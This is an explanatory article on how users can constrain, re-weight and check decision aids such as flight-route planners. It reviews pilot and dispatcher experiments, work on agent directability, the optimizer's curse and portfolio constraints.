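# Constraining, re-weighting and checking a decision aid: what users can set before it answers, and what this does for reliability

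## What can a user change in a decision aid before it answers?

A decision aid is software that recommends, ranks, predicts or warns while a person makes the decision. Examples include a flight planner that proposes a route around a storm, a hospital alarm, and a chatbot that suggests a diagnosis. Accounts of how people use such software often start when the answer appears and the person either accepts it or overrides it by replacing it with another. Before the answer appears, many aids also let users rule out some answers, change how much each consideration counts, set the level at which a warning sounds, name a condition to watch for, or work out a solution themselves and have the software evaluate it. Researchers have argued for such controls since the 1980s, mainly because they doubted that a person who sees only the finished answer can reliably catch a bad one.

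Software for rerouting airliners around thunderstorms offers all of these controls, though they are spread across several programs. In 2012, NASA and American Airlines tested one called Dynamic Weather Routes at the airline's operations center in Fort Worth. *Operational Evaluation of Dynamic Weather Routes at American Airlines* (McNally, Sheth and colleagues, 2013) describes how the program continuously searched for flights with large course changes in their plans and looked for a quicker way past the weather. When it found one, it added the flight to a list that refreshed every 12 seconds and played a sound for each new flight. A coordinator opened the proposed route on a map, consulted the flight's dispatcher, and pressed one of three buttons. "Accept" meant that both of them found the route workable. "Cancel" meant that they were turning it down for now but might
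 reconsider it later. "Reject" meant that they had ruled it out, and it brought up questions about their reasons.

Those buttons apply to a finished answer. The other controls change what the software searches for, how it ranks the results, or when it alerts anyone.

### The controls on a route planner

The solution space is the set of all options an aid could return. For a route planner, this is every permitted sequence of waypoints and altitudes between the aircraft and an airport, usually a very large number. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) built a test program that let pilots narrow this space. Pilots set the worst turbulence and heaviest precipitation they would tolerate, named a destination, and asked for the shortest route within those limits. Choosing "light" precipitation excluded every area where the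 forecast showed anything heavier.

A limit of that kind is a hard constraint, a condition every returned option must meet. A soft constraint is a condition the aid may break at a stated penalty, for instance by counting each minute in rain as ten extra miles. The choice between them matters for options that only just break the condition. If a route clips the edge of a storm for one minute, a hard constraint removes it along with any route through the middle of the storm, while a soft constraint keeps it but ranks it lower.

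People can also impose a constraint outside the software. For the Fort Worth trial, the airline agreed with the local air traffic control center not to request reroutes for flights leaving Dallas/Fort Worth while they were below 24,000 feet or within 100 nautical miles of the airport. It also agreed not to request reroutes that would take a flight into an overfull sector of airspace within half an hour. Staff had to follow these rules even if the software's search found a reroute that broke them.

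Many options usually remain after the constraints are applied, so the aid needs a way to choose among them. It scores them with a formula called its objective function and picks the best. The considerations in the formula are its factors, and a weight is the number that sets how much a factor counts. Airline crews already enter such a weight. An Airbus brochure describes a flight management computer that minimizes fuel, time or cost under constraints the crew can select, such as altitude or arrival time. The balance between fuel and time depends on the cost index, and *Fuel Conservation Strategies* (Roberson, 2007) defines this index as the cost of time in dollars per hour divided by the cost of fuel in cents per pound. The airline calculates the index, the crew enters it, and the computer uses it to derive the most economical speeds.

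If time costs $1,500 an hour and fuel costs 50 cents a pound, the index is 30. An hour is then worth 3,000 pounds of fuel, or 50 pounds a minute. A faster speed that saves six minutes but burns 400 extra pounds is not worthwhile, because six minutes are worth only 300 pounds. Raising the index to 60, with the same aircraft and weather, makes those six minutes worth 600 pounds, so the faster speed becomes the better choice.

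The right weight changes with prices. Jeppesen (2026), a supplier of flight-planning software, reports a rise in fuel's share of airline operating expenses from 25.4 to 31.4 percent in a single year. An index calculated before such a rise will probably give fuel too little weight afterwards. The list of factors can change too. According to *Can airlines avoid contrails?*, American Airlines and its partners tested planning that also accounted for warming from contrails on more than 2,400 transatlantic flights over 17 weeks in early 2025. A planner that treats warming as another factor needs a number for how much fuel is worth burning to avoid a given amount of warming.

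A threshold is the score above which an aid raises an alert or puts a case in a category. Dynamic Weather Routes alerted the coordinators when a reroute would save more than an adjustable amount of flying time, such as five minutes. Raising the threshold to ten minutes would have produced fewer alerts without changing the routes themselves.

A threshold applies to a score that the aid already computes, but a user may want to monitor something outside that score. Smith, Layton and McCoy, in *Graphical Interfaces for Cooperative Planning Systems*, raised this possibility in early design notes for the pilots' test program. They planned alarms to draw the pilot's attention to critical data, and asked in a parenthesis whether the pilot should also be able to "alarm" the computer. With such a design, a pilot who suspects that a forecast is too optimistic could ask for a warning if the gap between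 two storm cells starts to close.

The last control lets users search for solutions themselves. Coordinators at American could drag a proposed route to different waypoints, or open the planner for any of the airline's flights, including those the software had never listed. The software then calculated the time saved, the distance from the weather, the congestion and the conflicts with other traffic. Pilots in the test program could similarly click on navigation points, and the computer filled in fuel, arrival time and recommended altitudes. In critiquing, a closely related method, the user proposes a solution and the aid looks for faults in it.

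A formula shows where each control acts. From the solution space, and among the options that meet every hard constraint, the aid returns the option *x* with the smallest value of

w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + p·v(x)

Each *f* is a factor, such as pounds of fuel or minutes of flight, and each *w* is its weight. The term *v(x)* measures how far the option breaks a soft constraint, and *p* is the penalty for breaking it. The aid issues an alert if the best option beats the current plan by more than the threshold. A user can remove candidates for *x* by adding a hard constraint, change a *w* by changing the cost index, or supply an *x* directly by drawing a route.

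An override by itself changes none of these quantities, so the aid will give a similar answer in the next similar case and the user will have to catch it again. A setting affects every later case until someone changes it, so both its benefits and its harms accumulate.

### Why accepting or rejecting seemed too little

Designers wanted such controls because every aid uses an incomplete model. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues expected the software's model of any complex real-world task to have gaps, whether the software relied on optimization or on rules taken from experts. For the trial at American, McNally and colleagues assumed that the airline and air traffic control would use their ordinary procedures to settle whatever the program did not model. Pilots also have information that never reaches the computer. The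 design notes by Smith and colleagues mention, for example, what a crew sees from the cockpit and hears from other aircraft.

Brittleness is an aid's tendency to give poor answers in situations its designers did not model. For example, the route search program that Layton and colleagues built treated weather forecasts as certain, so it could recommend a route that was only as safe as the forecast was accurate. The experimenters used this flaw to test whether pilots would notice it. According to *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, the typical "safety valve" is to keep a person in the loop to make the final decision.

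*Cognitive Technologies*, a 1985 article in *AI Magazine* by the Westinghouse researcher David Woods, was an influential early criticism of the role that expert systems of the time gave their users. These programs applied specialists' knowledge to problems such as choosing an antibiotic. Woods described a typical session with an imaginary one. The user starts the program, which then controls what data the user must supply. It delivers a solution, perhaps with a justification if the user asks for one, and the user acts on it or overrides it. The user's two jobs are therefore to gather data for the machine and to filter out its bad solutions. Woods thought designers had ended up using the human as an interface between the machine and its environment.

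He gave the extreme example of some designers who, worried that doctors would not accept their programs, suggested letting doctors enter the facts they thought important "even if they are not used internally". Entering facts that the program ignores might well make users more content, but it cannot improve the program's decisions. A user's sense of being in control is therefore poor evidence that a control works.

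Woods was most troubled by the filtering job, in which the person is responsible for the outcome but has only two practical options. He foresaw that some users would cope by rejecting everything, finding grounds to call the machine unreliable. Others would stop overriding the computer, because the consequences of doing so wrongly are too serious. The second habit leads to over-reliance, which means accepting a wrong answer when the user could have known better. Woods added that very little was known about how well people tell good machine solutions from bad ones, and that users who no longer solve problems themselves may lose the skill that filtering requires.

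He also quoted a complaint about circuit-design software. The program lays out the whole circuit but leaves five wires for the engineer to connect. The engineer does not know why the program put anything where it did, and "must rethink the entire problem from the beginning". The program saves the engineer very little work because the engineer has no part in the layout until the program has failed to complete it.

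Woods wanted the adviser to be more like a member of staff. It would answer questions such as what would happen if the user did *x*, or what side effects *x* has, and warn of missing preconditions, while the person stayed in charge of the problem. He drew partly on studies of people advising other people. In those studies, the unsatisfactory sessions were the ones the adviser controlled, and they often ended with a solution to a related problem rather than the real one.

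Woods's argument was about an imaginary system, and he left readers to judge how closely real products resembled it. It depends heavily on users knowing relevant things that the program does not. He held that person and machine each have partial, overlapping expertise, and called the assumption that the user is essentially incompetent "almost always unwarranted". His view was easy to accept for the expert systems of 1985, but it needs checking task by task for an aid that beats its users on most cases. Johnson and Vera (2019) nevertheless argue that more intelligent technology needs more skill at collaborating with people, though they concede this seems counterintuitive.

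Bhatt and Mayer (2026), in *Toward a Unified Framework for Collaborative Design of Human-AI Interaction*, propose letting users accept, reject or modify an AI system's suggestions at any time. They have not built or tested the system. In one of their scenarios, a warehouse robot plans to stop at 1.5 meters and the operator says "1m instead". The robot replans and stores the correction as a preference for later, so an override can also serve as a setting.

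### Directability, and rules set in advance

Woods's imaginary consultant lacked what researchers came to call directability. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) use the word for users' ability to redirect a machine's activities fluently when they recognize a need to intervene. They pair it with observability, which is users' ability to see what the automation is doing and what it will do next, and argue that designers have to build in both from the beginning. The two depend on each other. For example, a pilot who cannot see that the route search treats the forecast as certain has no reason to tighten its limits. *Ten challenges for making automation a 'team player' in joint human-agent activity* (2020) lists directability with two other requirements, that the partners can predict each other and that they share the relevant knowledge and assumptions.

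Karen Myers and David Morley of the research institute SRI International turned the idea into working software. They dealt with agents, programs that choose and carry out actions on their own. Myers and Morley (2001), in *Human Directability of Agents*, have a human supervisor define policies that influence the agents while they operate. Their prototype simulates relief work after a hurricane in Central America, with one agent for each truck or helicopter. A commander cannot manage every vehicle, so the commander writes standing rules. Myers and Morley (2001), in *Directing Agent Communities*, give examples of what such rules might require of the agents:

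- get permission before abandoning a survey task with a priority above 3
- consult the supervisor when choosing sites for staging bases
- use helicopters for surveys only in sectors that trucks are not expected to reach for more than a week
- keep two helicopters in reserve for emergency evacuations
- send a report when a designated event occurs, such as a medical emergency.

The helicopter rules constrain the solution space, and the reporting rule is a condition to watch for. Under the permission rule, when something happens, the agent finds the plans in its library that apply, ranks them, and checks whether the top one requires permission. If it does, the agent asks the supervisor. If the supervisor refuses, the agent moves to the next plan, and continues until it finds a permitted one or runs out. With policies of this kind, the agent can only choose among plans it already has.

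Myers and Morley expected guidance to improve performance in many applications, since few plan libraries match a supervisor's experience and breadth of knowledge. This is Woods's premise again, and they offered it as a reason for the design without comparing results with and without the rules. In *Resolving Conflicts in Agent Guidance*, Myers and Morley (2002) also show how a sensible rule can fail. They imagine a supervisor who tells the agents to take on every medical emergency that involves more than five people. If such an emergency comes in when all the vehicles are busy, no agent can take it on, and the rule rules out the only other response, which is to ignore it. The supervisor plainly wanted a vehicle freed, but this required an additional mechanism that could drop a troublesome rule or change what the agents were already doing.

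Evidence on any of these controls has to show both whether it corrects errors the aid would have made and whether it adds errors of the user's own. Suppose an aid is right in a share *a* of cases, and a control lets users correct a share *c* of its wrong answers but leads them to spoil a share *s* of its right ones. Accuracy rises only if (1 − *a*)·*c* is greater than *a*·*s*. This means *c* must be more than 1.5 times *s* if the aid is right 60 percent of the time, and more than 9 times *s* if it is right 90 percent of the time.

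## Does setting constraints stop people accepting a bad recommendation?

Setting constraints does not always stop people accepting a bad recommendation, although having a part in producing the answer might help them notice when it is bad. Layton and colleagues tested this with the Flight Planning Testbed, a route-planning program they had built for pilots. In the one case where the program's first suggestion was poor, three of the ten pilots who could set constraints chose the poor route, compared with one of the ten who had to draw every route themselves and four of the ten who received the suggestion automatically. These groups are too small to show that the designs differ in how often they lead to a bad choice. The pilots' actions and comments are more informative, because they show how a sensible-looking limit produced a bad route and why experienced people accepted it.

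### Three designs and four storms

The 30 volunteers flew for eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours as commercial pilots. The experimenters randomly assigned ten to each version of the program, and spent about half of each three-hour session on training.

- In the sketching version, pilots had to draw every route themselves, one navigation point after another.
- The constraint version kept the sketching tool and added the search for the shortest route within the pilot's limits on turbulence and precipitation.
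- The automatic version had both tools, and it also displayed a suggested route at the start of each case. The program found this route with default limits of no turbulence and no precipitation.

All three versions offered the same map, current weather and one-hour forecast. Each pilot thought aloud while working through four cases, always in the same order. The experimenters told pilots in the automatic group they could accept the suggestion, keep the original plan or develop their own.

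| Case | Choice counted (pilots out of ten) | Sketching | Constraints | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The program's northern route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | The faster northern side of the storm | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | The poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | The northern route, which was shorter but lay in the direction the storm was moving | 5 | 5 | 7 |

In Case 1, a solid line of thunderstorms blocked a flight from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago. All 30 pilots went north around it. Eighteen of the 20 who had the search took the program's route, which passed fairly close to the storm. Only two of the sketchers chose that route, and six chose one farther north. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p < 0.004).

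The sketchers also compared more routes. Six of them worked out more than one specific route, compared with one pilot in each of the other groups. Four sketchers drew routes on both sides of the storm, and nobody else did. On these measures, the pilots who set their own constraints behaved just like those who received a suggestion unasked. They also had the sketching tool, but most of them had little reason to use it once the search had returned an acceptable-looking route.

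Layton and colleagues traced the wider margin to one decision that pilots had to make when sketching a route. At a waypoint coded DPR, a pilot could either turn toward the destination or continue north of the storm for another leg. To draw that leg, pilots had to zoom in on the map, where they could see that the turn toward the destination ran close to the forecast storm. This led them to ask what would happen if the storm moved farther than forecast. One said, "Let's take a look at how much further north we could go". All but two of the 20 pilots with the search looked at the finished route on a map of the whole country, often without displaying the airways, and concluded that it was fine. They had access to the same forecast, but nothing in their task made them look closely at that turn.

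The researchers had predicted in general terms that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but they had not foreseen that the sketchers would fly farther north in this case. They thought they had made the same mistake as the pilots in the automatic group, and that general predictions about a design cannot replace working through specific scenarios and testing with users.

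All the northern routes in Case 1 were reasonable, so the extra caution brought no measurable benefit there. Sketching also led two of the people who sketched to leave the original route later than was best for fuel, because there were many possible turning points to try.

These drawbacks were clearer in Case 2, a flight from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois, with a storm that pilots could pass on either side. The southern storm cell looked smaller, but the winds were better to the north. Four of the ten sketchers went south, which took about eight minutes longer and burned about 3 percent more fuel. Three of the sketchers never opened the wind display. Only three of the constraint-setters opened it, yet nine constraint-setters went north because the computer search had found the better side. All ten pilots in the automatic group also went north, and the difference between the groups was again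 statistically significant (p < 0.044). Computer search therefore improved choices when the program's model included the factors that mattered.

### Why the strictest limits gave the riskier route

For Case 3, the experimenters wanted a situation that the model did not cover. They used real weather data for a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio. Thunderstorms were scattered over a wide area, with tops between 28,000 and 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could not climb above 33,000. The pilot could go east or west of the original route.

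Pilots who set limits of no turbulence and no precipitation got a more dangerous route than those who allowed light amounts of both. Under the stricter limits, the program returned an eastern route that ran between two large, severe storm cells and came extremely close to the forecast position of an intense one. Summer thunderstorms in Texas are volatile, so the two cells could have grown together and closed the gap. Under the looser limits, the program returned a western route, which the researchers considered clearly better.

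The program did what the pilots had asked. It treated the forecast as certain, so it compared each limit with the weather forecast along the route. The gap between the storms was clear on the forecast map, so the eastern route met the strictest limits. The western route must have broken at least one of them, since the search returned it only after the limits were loosened.

Suppose a western route is certain to have light turbulence, while an eastern route is forecast to be clear but has a 10 percent chance that severe storms will close over it. A limit of "no turbulence" removes the western route and keeps the eastern one. The program's calculation does not include the 10 percent chance of storms, so changing the limit cannot make the program account for it. The program checks whether the worst weather forecast on a route is below the limit, but the pilot cares about the probability that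 the actual weather will be dangerous. A stricter limit usually reduces this probability, since routes with milder forecasts tend to be safer. It can increase the probability when the clearest air on the forecast map lies in narrow gaps between storms.

The strict limits gave a route that was probably less safe and no shorter. Loosening a limit keeps every route that was available before and adds others, so if the search then switches from the eastern route to the western one, the western route must be at least as short by the program's measure.

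Pilots also could not ask for a minimum distance from a severe storm or for a route that would still be safe if the forecast proved wrong. Such a limit might well have removed the eastern route. The experiment is therefore better evidence about limits on forecast weather than about constraints in general.

One pilot ran into this restriction in Case 4, where there was a single storm near Dallas, on the way from Albuquerque to New Orleans. He asked for a route with no turbulence or precipitation and got one passing north of the storm. He then noticed that he might be able to fly over the storm and relaxed both limits to "light", but the program returned the northern route again. After thinking about where the storm might go, he chose a southern route to be sure of avoiding the weather. He had to sketch this route himself because the program had no setting for the margin he wanted.

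Nine other pilots also chose to go south in that case. The southern route took three minutes longer and burned 368 more pounds of fuel, about 2 percent, but the storm was moving northeast and pilots' usual rule is to pass upwind of one. Layton and colleagues saw no objective way to decide which group was right. They took the split as a reason to let people create their own alternatives even when the computer offers suggestions.

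### How much the Case 3 numbers can bear

Smith and colleagues write that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment". The ratio is correct, but it compares four pilots with one. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.30, which means that if the designs made no difference, random assignment would produce a gap at least this large about three times in ten. In the two groups that had the search, seven of 20 pilots accepted the amendment, against one of ten in the group without it, which gives a p-value of about 0.21. If the true acceptance rates were 10 and 40 percent, an experiment would need roughly 30 to 40 pilots per group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

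The count for the constraint group is less certain still. Smith and McCoy (1991), in *Enroute Flight Planning*, gave preliminary results for 27 of the pilots. One of seven sketchers, none of nine constraint-setters and four of ten pilots in the automatic group had chosen the poor route. The published figure for the constraint group is three of ten. One more pilot cannot add three more choices, so the researchers presumably reclassified some routes. Pilots who asked for a route themselves looked safer than anyone else on the early count, and only the unrequested suggestion looked harmful, but on the published count the constraint-setters did almost as badly as the automatic group.

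The order of the cases may also have contributed. The poor suggestion came in the third case for every pilot, after two cases in which the program's routes had been good. Only the groups with the search could have learned from those two cases to trust the program, which could explain part of any difference in Case 3.

The four cases also can't be combined to find the best design overall, because the researchers included Case 3 for its bad suggestion, and this doesn't show how often such cases arise on real flights. If they are very rare, the fuel and time saved in cases like Case 2 might outweigh the occasional poor choice, although a poor choice near a severe storm could be far worse than eight minutes of delay. Six of the ten pilots in the automatic group replaced the bad suggestion in Case 3, and none of them gave up the better side of the storm in Case 2. In this small sample, the pilots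 were a useful check on the program, though perhaps a weaker one than if they had started without its suggestion.

### Why the researchers rejected "over-reliance" as an explanation

According to Smith and McCoy, the four pilots in the automatic group who took the eastern route concluded in the debriefing that it was a very poor choice. They could have known better, so their choice fits the usual definition of over-reliance. Layton and colleagues objected that this label does not explain the choice, and that it suggests a blind acceptance they did not observe.

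In Case 3, nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out routes on both sides of the weather, compared with five of the sketchers and only three of the constraint-setters. So the group that made the most poor choices also explored the most, and most of its members had compared the suggestion with an alternative.

Some pilots went wrong when they compared the routes. Several in the automatic group noted the suggested eastern route, then produced a western one by sketching it or changing the limits. The turbulence display showed them moderate turbulence at some altitudes over the last third of the western route. They rejected that route for this reason alone, saw no other plausible option, and went back to the suggestion. They showed no sign of considering how reliable the forecast was around the eastern route. One pilot in the constraint group dealt with the same turbulence by raising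 the altitude of one leg, and he chose the western route.

Psychologists use the term elimination by aspects for the strategy of discarding an option because it fails on one criterion, without comparing it with the others on everything that matters. In Case 3, this strategy favored the suggested eastern route because the western route's fault was visible on a display, while the eastern route's fault depended on doubts about the forecast that no display showed. The eastern route was also the only option left after the pilots had eliminated the western one.

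The strategy can lead to the same mistake without any suggestion. The one sketcher who chose the eastern route built it leg by leg, each time picking the next waypoint that kept him away from the nearest storm. These choices took him into the gap between the two severe cells. In the debriefing, he too said that the western route was clearly preferable. Planning one leg at a time had made pilots more cautious in Case 1, but here it kept this pilot from comparing the eastern and western routes as a whole.

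Other sketchers had trouble finding any good route. Two of them made six attempts each before settling on one, and another flew around the eastern side of the weather, using 24 percent more fuel than the more reasonable western route. When planning the first part of the flight, some pilots looked at the forecast display when they needed the current weather, and seemed unaware of which display they had open.

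This account is more useful to a designer than the word "over-reliance" because it identifies things a designer could change, such as which faults the display makes visible and which option remains by default. But the evidence for it is less solid than the counts, because the researchers inferred it afterwards from pilots' comments and actions, and in Case 3 from only a few people.

### Dispatchers, and the timing of the suggestion

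Airline dispatchers also change flight plans, usually from the ground and for many flights at once. Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993) repeated the experiment with 27 dispatchers in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*. They asked whether pilots and dispatchers handle such problems well, and also when a computer's suggestion improves or worsens a dispatcher's planning and how it changes the dispatcher's reasoning.

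Smith, McCoy and Layton then analyzed both groups in their 1997 article, *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*. They concluded that a suggestion that appears early in a person's own evaluation of a problem can significantly influence how they assess the situation and evaluate the alternatives. If so, asking users to make the final decision is a weak safeguard, because the suggestion has already affected the judgment that is supposed to check it. Their conclusion does not establish how many more people will accept a bad route.

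It does suggest a remedy, which is to let people examine the problem before they see the computer's answer. Hayes, Larson and Ravinder's *Weasel* tested this in a different field, military planning. The Weasel program is for planners who need to anticipate what an enemy might do. Users state assumptions about the enemy's position, resources and habits, and the program lists every arrangement of enemy units that fits them. Some of its rules are optional, such as the rule that the enemy will cover every avenue of approach. Users can read the other rules but can't change them.

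Eighteen members of the US Army and Air Force took part, five of them experts with at least six years' experience. Each worked on three scenarios and used three methods:

- produce a set of possible enemy arrangements by hand, then see Weasel's set and choose between the two
- produce a set by hand, then see Weasel's and revise one's own
- see Weasel's set first, then produce one's own.

In one scenario, Weasel's set left out the arrangements in which the enemy protected every approach. Two evaluators with army experience scored all the answers from 1 to 10, and their scores agreed closely.

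Across all the scenarios, access to Weasel's answers improved the quality of the participants' solutions (p = 0.018). The improvement was significant for the less experienced participants but not for the experts. On the scenario with the incomplete set, average quality did not change significantly in either direction. Five people nevertheless repeated Weasel's omission after seeing its answers, and three of the five were experts. Only one person made the same omission when working by hand. (At one point the paper puts the number who repeated the mistake at three of 18, but the rest of its analysis uses five.)

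The study does not settle whether working alone first stops people repeating Weasel's omission. Of the five who repeated it, four had produced their own solutions before seeing Weasel's, and Hayes and colleagues concluded that they had not found the benefit reported for the flight planner. This is limited evidence against a benefit, because two of the three methods began with the participant's own work. If the methods were spread evenly across the scenarios, about 12 people worked alone first on the incomplete scenario and six saw Weasel's answers first. The rates would then be four of 12 and one of six, and chance could easily produce that difference. Later "answer first" experiments and work on critiquing took up the question.

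The two programs also failed in different ways: the flight planner offered one risky route, while Weasel offered a list that lacked some important possibilities. Hayes and colleagues suspected that a single risky answer is more dangerous. Someone who receives an incomplete list can add to it, and its valid entries may still be useful. But an omission may be harder to notice, because the user has to think of something that is not on the screen, and three of the five experts missed Weasel's omission.

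Weasel's optional rules resemble the limits on the flight planner, but the Weasel experiment measured what people did with the program's answers. Hayes and colleagues did not establish whether changing the constraints makes the program more useful, or at what point more controls would become a burden.

### Designs that make users compare routes

Smith and McCoy criticised the advice to "keep the person in the loop", because pilots and dispatchers make mistakes too and have time to examine only a limited number of options. Smith and McCoy wanted designers to ask which situations can arise, how likely each is, how the computer would perform in it, and how different people would perform with the computer's help. Designers could then compare the expected benefits and drawbacks of each design.

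Layton and colleagues proposed two ways to keep the flight planner's computer search while making pilots look at the data they had skipped. In the first, the pilot would set limits, such as a maximum of light turbulence, and the program would hide or dim every airway segment on the map that exceeded them. The pilot would then build a route from the remaining segments. In the second, the program would find the best route of each kind, such as the best one north of a storm and the best one south of it, and the pilot would choose between them.

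Both designs would make pilots choose between alternatives, and the researchers expected this to make them look at the weather data again. The first would not by itself solve the problem in Case 3. If the program still treated the forecast as certain, the segments through the gap between the storms would stay bright under the strictest limits, and some segments of the safer western route would probably disappear. The second design looks more promising for that case because it would show the eastern and western routes together, whatever limits the pilot had set. But several pilots in the automatic group had both routes in front of them and chose the eastern one.

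Layton and colleagues therefore also suggested an alerting function that would warn the pilot when a route came too close to a developing problem, or prevent the program from suggesting such a route. This would add the safety margin that the pilots could not set, though the designers would have to anticipate the danger. They also suggested that flight crews and dispatchers review each other's proposals, so that a second person evaluated each plan. They warned that people might fixate on the options the computer displayed and miss a better one, or fail to notice that an option was poor. The participants who repeated Weasel's omission seem to have made this kind of mistake with several options in front of them.

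Layton and colleagues presented the two main designs as speculation and tested neither. Hayes and colleagues, writing after the 1997 article, still described displaying several computed options as untested, and their own experiment did not compare showing one option with showing several. So no experiment has directly shown that pruning route segments, or showing the best route of each kind, reduces bad choices.

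Software suppliers are already doing something similar. In May 2026, Skywise (2026) described a flight-planning release that fully computes several routes at once, whereas dispatchers previously compared estimates. Dispatchers can sort the routes by attributes such as fuel burn and distance, and a color code shows whether each reroute is valid and compliant. Each route need not be the best of a different kind, so several could pass on the same side of a storm. The color code can reflect only the rules the software checks, and the eastern route in Case 3 had passed every check the pilots' program made.

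## What does ruling out options do to the answer an aid returns?

If an aid searches every option, ruling some out can never raise the best score it finds. Ruling options out can still lead to a better decision, because the score may contain errors or leave out something the user cares about, or there may be too many options for the aid to search. It can also remove the option the user would have wanted, or leave no options at all.

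### How a limit changes the best answer

Suppose an aid plans the load of a cargo aircraft. Each tonne of parcels earns $300 and takes 2 worker-hours to load, and each tonne of flowers earns $600 and takes 6. The aircraft can carry 10 tonnes, the loading crew has 36 worker-hours, and the cold store on board holds at most 8 tonnes of flowers. The options that meet every hard constraint form the feasible set, which here is every mix of parcels and flowers within these three limits. The aid searches this set for the mix that earns the most.

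The best load is 6 tonnes of parcels and 4 of flowers, which earns $4,200. It uses all 10 tonnes and all 36 hours, so those two constraints are binding, and tightening either would force a different load. The cold-store constraint is slack because the flowers fill only half the space, so the user could lower that limit to 5 tonnes without changing the answer.

The shadow price of a constraint is how much the best score would improve, per unit, if the user relaxed the constraint slightly. With one more worker-hour, the best load becomes 5.75 tonnes of parcels and 4.25 tonnes of flowers, which earns $75 more, so the shadow price of an hour is $75. An extra tonne of capacity would be worth $150, and extra cold storage would be worth nothing. These prices hold only near the current limits. At 52 hours, the flowers fill the cold store, so additional hours would not increase earnings.

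Shadow prices show what a limit costs, which also helps users set penalties for soft constraints. Suppose the user allows overtime but sets a penalty for each hour. At $100 an hour the aid schedules no overtime, because an extra hour brings in only $75. At $50 an hour it schedules 16 hours, stopping only because the cold store is full. A user who doesn't know the shadow price could easily choose either penalty and be surprised by the plan.

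Suppose a contract requires at least 7 tonnes of flowers. The flowers alone would take 42 worker-hours, which exceeds the limit of 36, so no load meets every constraint and the problem is infeasible. The emergency rule in the hurricane-relief prototype failed in the same way when every vehicle was busy. An aid that reports only "no solution" leaves the user to guess which limits conflict. A more helpful aid would identify the conflict between the contract and the 36-hour limit, or treat the hours as a soft constraint and return the plan with the least overtime.

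### Why a wrong limit can help

An aid's scores are estimates, and picking the highest one favors options whose scores are too high. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, works through an example from the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler, who call this effect the optimizer's curse. In the example, every option has a true value of zero, and the aid's estimates are unbiased, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of one. The highest of five estimates still averages 1.16, and the highest of ten averages 1.54. With ten options, the highest estimate is too low only if all ten are too low, which happens about one time in a thousand.

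The effect doesn't depend on the options being equally good. Let *c* be the option the aid chooses and *b* the one that is truly best, and write *V* for an estimate and *μ* for a true value. Then

V(c) − μ(c) ≥ V(c) − μ(b) ≥ V(b) − μ(b)

The first step holds because no option is truly better than *b*, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than *c*. If the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero, so the overestimate on the left averages zero or more.

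Real differences between options make the overestimate smaller, though by less than Smith and Winkler first reported. In *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) gave new figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. If the values are one standard deviation apart, the chosen option looks 0.54 better than it is (the original figure was 0.22), and the aid picks the best option 73 percent of the time. At two standard deviations, the overestimate falls to 0.21 and the aid picks the best option 92 percent of the time. Errors that all options share also do less harm. For example, a mistaken fuel price moves the scores of all routes in the same direction, so it is less likely to put a bad route first.

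Removing five of the ten equal options at random would cut the overestimate from 1.54 to 1.16, but it wouldn't improve the choice. A limit improves the choice only if it removes options that are likely to score highest because of errors. Suppose a planner has the correct value for a familiar route, which is 1, and estimates for nine unfamiliar routes, with errors that have a standard deviation of 1. One of the nine is worth 1.5 and the other eight are worth nothing. If the planner picks the route with the highest score, it picks the best route about half the time and a worthless one about 42 percent of the time, and the average value of its choices is 0.84. A rule against unfamiliar routes always excludes the best route, but it raises the average to 1. If the errors were half as large, the planner would average 1.36 without the rule, and the rule would lower that to 1.

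A more direct remedy is to correct the scores. Smith and Winkler proposed combining each estimate with a prior judgment of what such options are usually worth, which pulls noisy scores back toward the typical value and removes the expected disappointment. Ben-Haim asks where the user would get the probabilities this requires. In one alternative he describes, the user states the lowest acceptable outcome and takes the option that could absorb the largest error before falling below it. In the simplest version, an option's robustness is its estimated value minus the required value, divided by the size of its typical error. If the user needs at least 6, an estimate of 8 with a typical error of 1 has a robustness of 2, while an estimate of 10 with a typical error of 4 has a robustness of 1. If the user needs at least 7.5, the second option is more robust.

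### The ban on short selling

*Risk Reduction in Large Portfolios* (Jagannathan and Ma, 2003) explained why a wrong limit can help investors. An investor who wants the least risky mix of stocks can have a program divide the money to minimize the variance of the return. The program needs a covariance matrix, a table of how much each stock's return varies and how closely each pair of stocks moves together. For 500 stocks, the program must estimate 125,250 different entries from past returns.

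The limit here is a ban on short selling, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. The ban often helped in practice, although earlier work by Green and Hollifield implied that it should hurt. They had argued that if one dominant influence drives all stocks, the truly best portfolios contain extreme short positions.

Jagannathan and Ma's explanation is that the ban has the same effect as correcting the covariance matrix. If *S* is the estimated matrix, the best portfolio under the ban is also the best portfolio without the ban for an adjusted matrix whose entries are

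S(i, j) − λ(i) − λ(j)

Here *λ(i)* is the shadow price of the ban for stock *i*, measured on half the variance, and it is zero for any stock the investor holds. The ban therefore lowers the entries for stocks that the program would otherwise sell short. These stocks mostly have high estimated covariances, and very high estimates are more likely than others to be too high.

Suppose, for example, that the program estimates a variance of 4 for stock A, a variance of 9 for stock B, and a covariance of 5. Without the ban on short selling, it puts 133 percent of the money in A, funding the extra 33 percent by selling B short, for an estimated variance of 3.67. With the ban, it puts all the money in A, for an estimated variance of 4. The shadow price for B is 1, so the ban has the same effect as lowering the covariance to 4 and B's variance to 7.

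If the estimates are right, the ban on short positions raises the portfolio's variance by 0.33. If the true covariance is instead 4.2, the best portfolio has a short position of about 4 percent, so the ban still excludes it. But the portfolio with the 33 percent short position then has a true variance of 4.38, which is higher than the variance of 4 under the ban.

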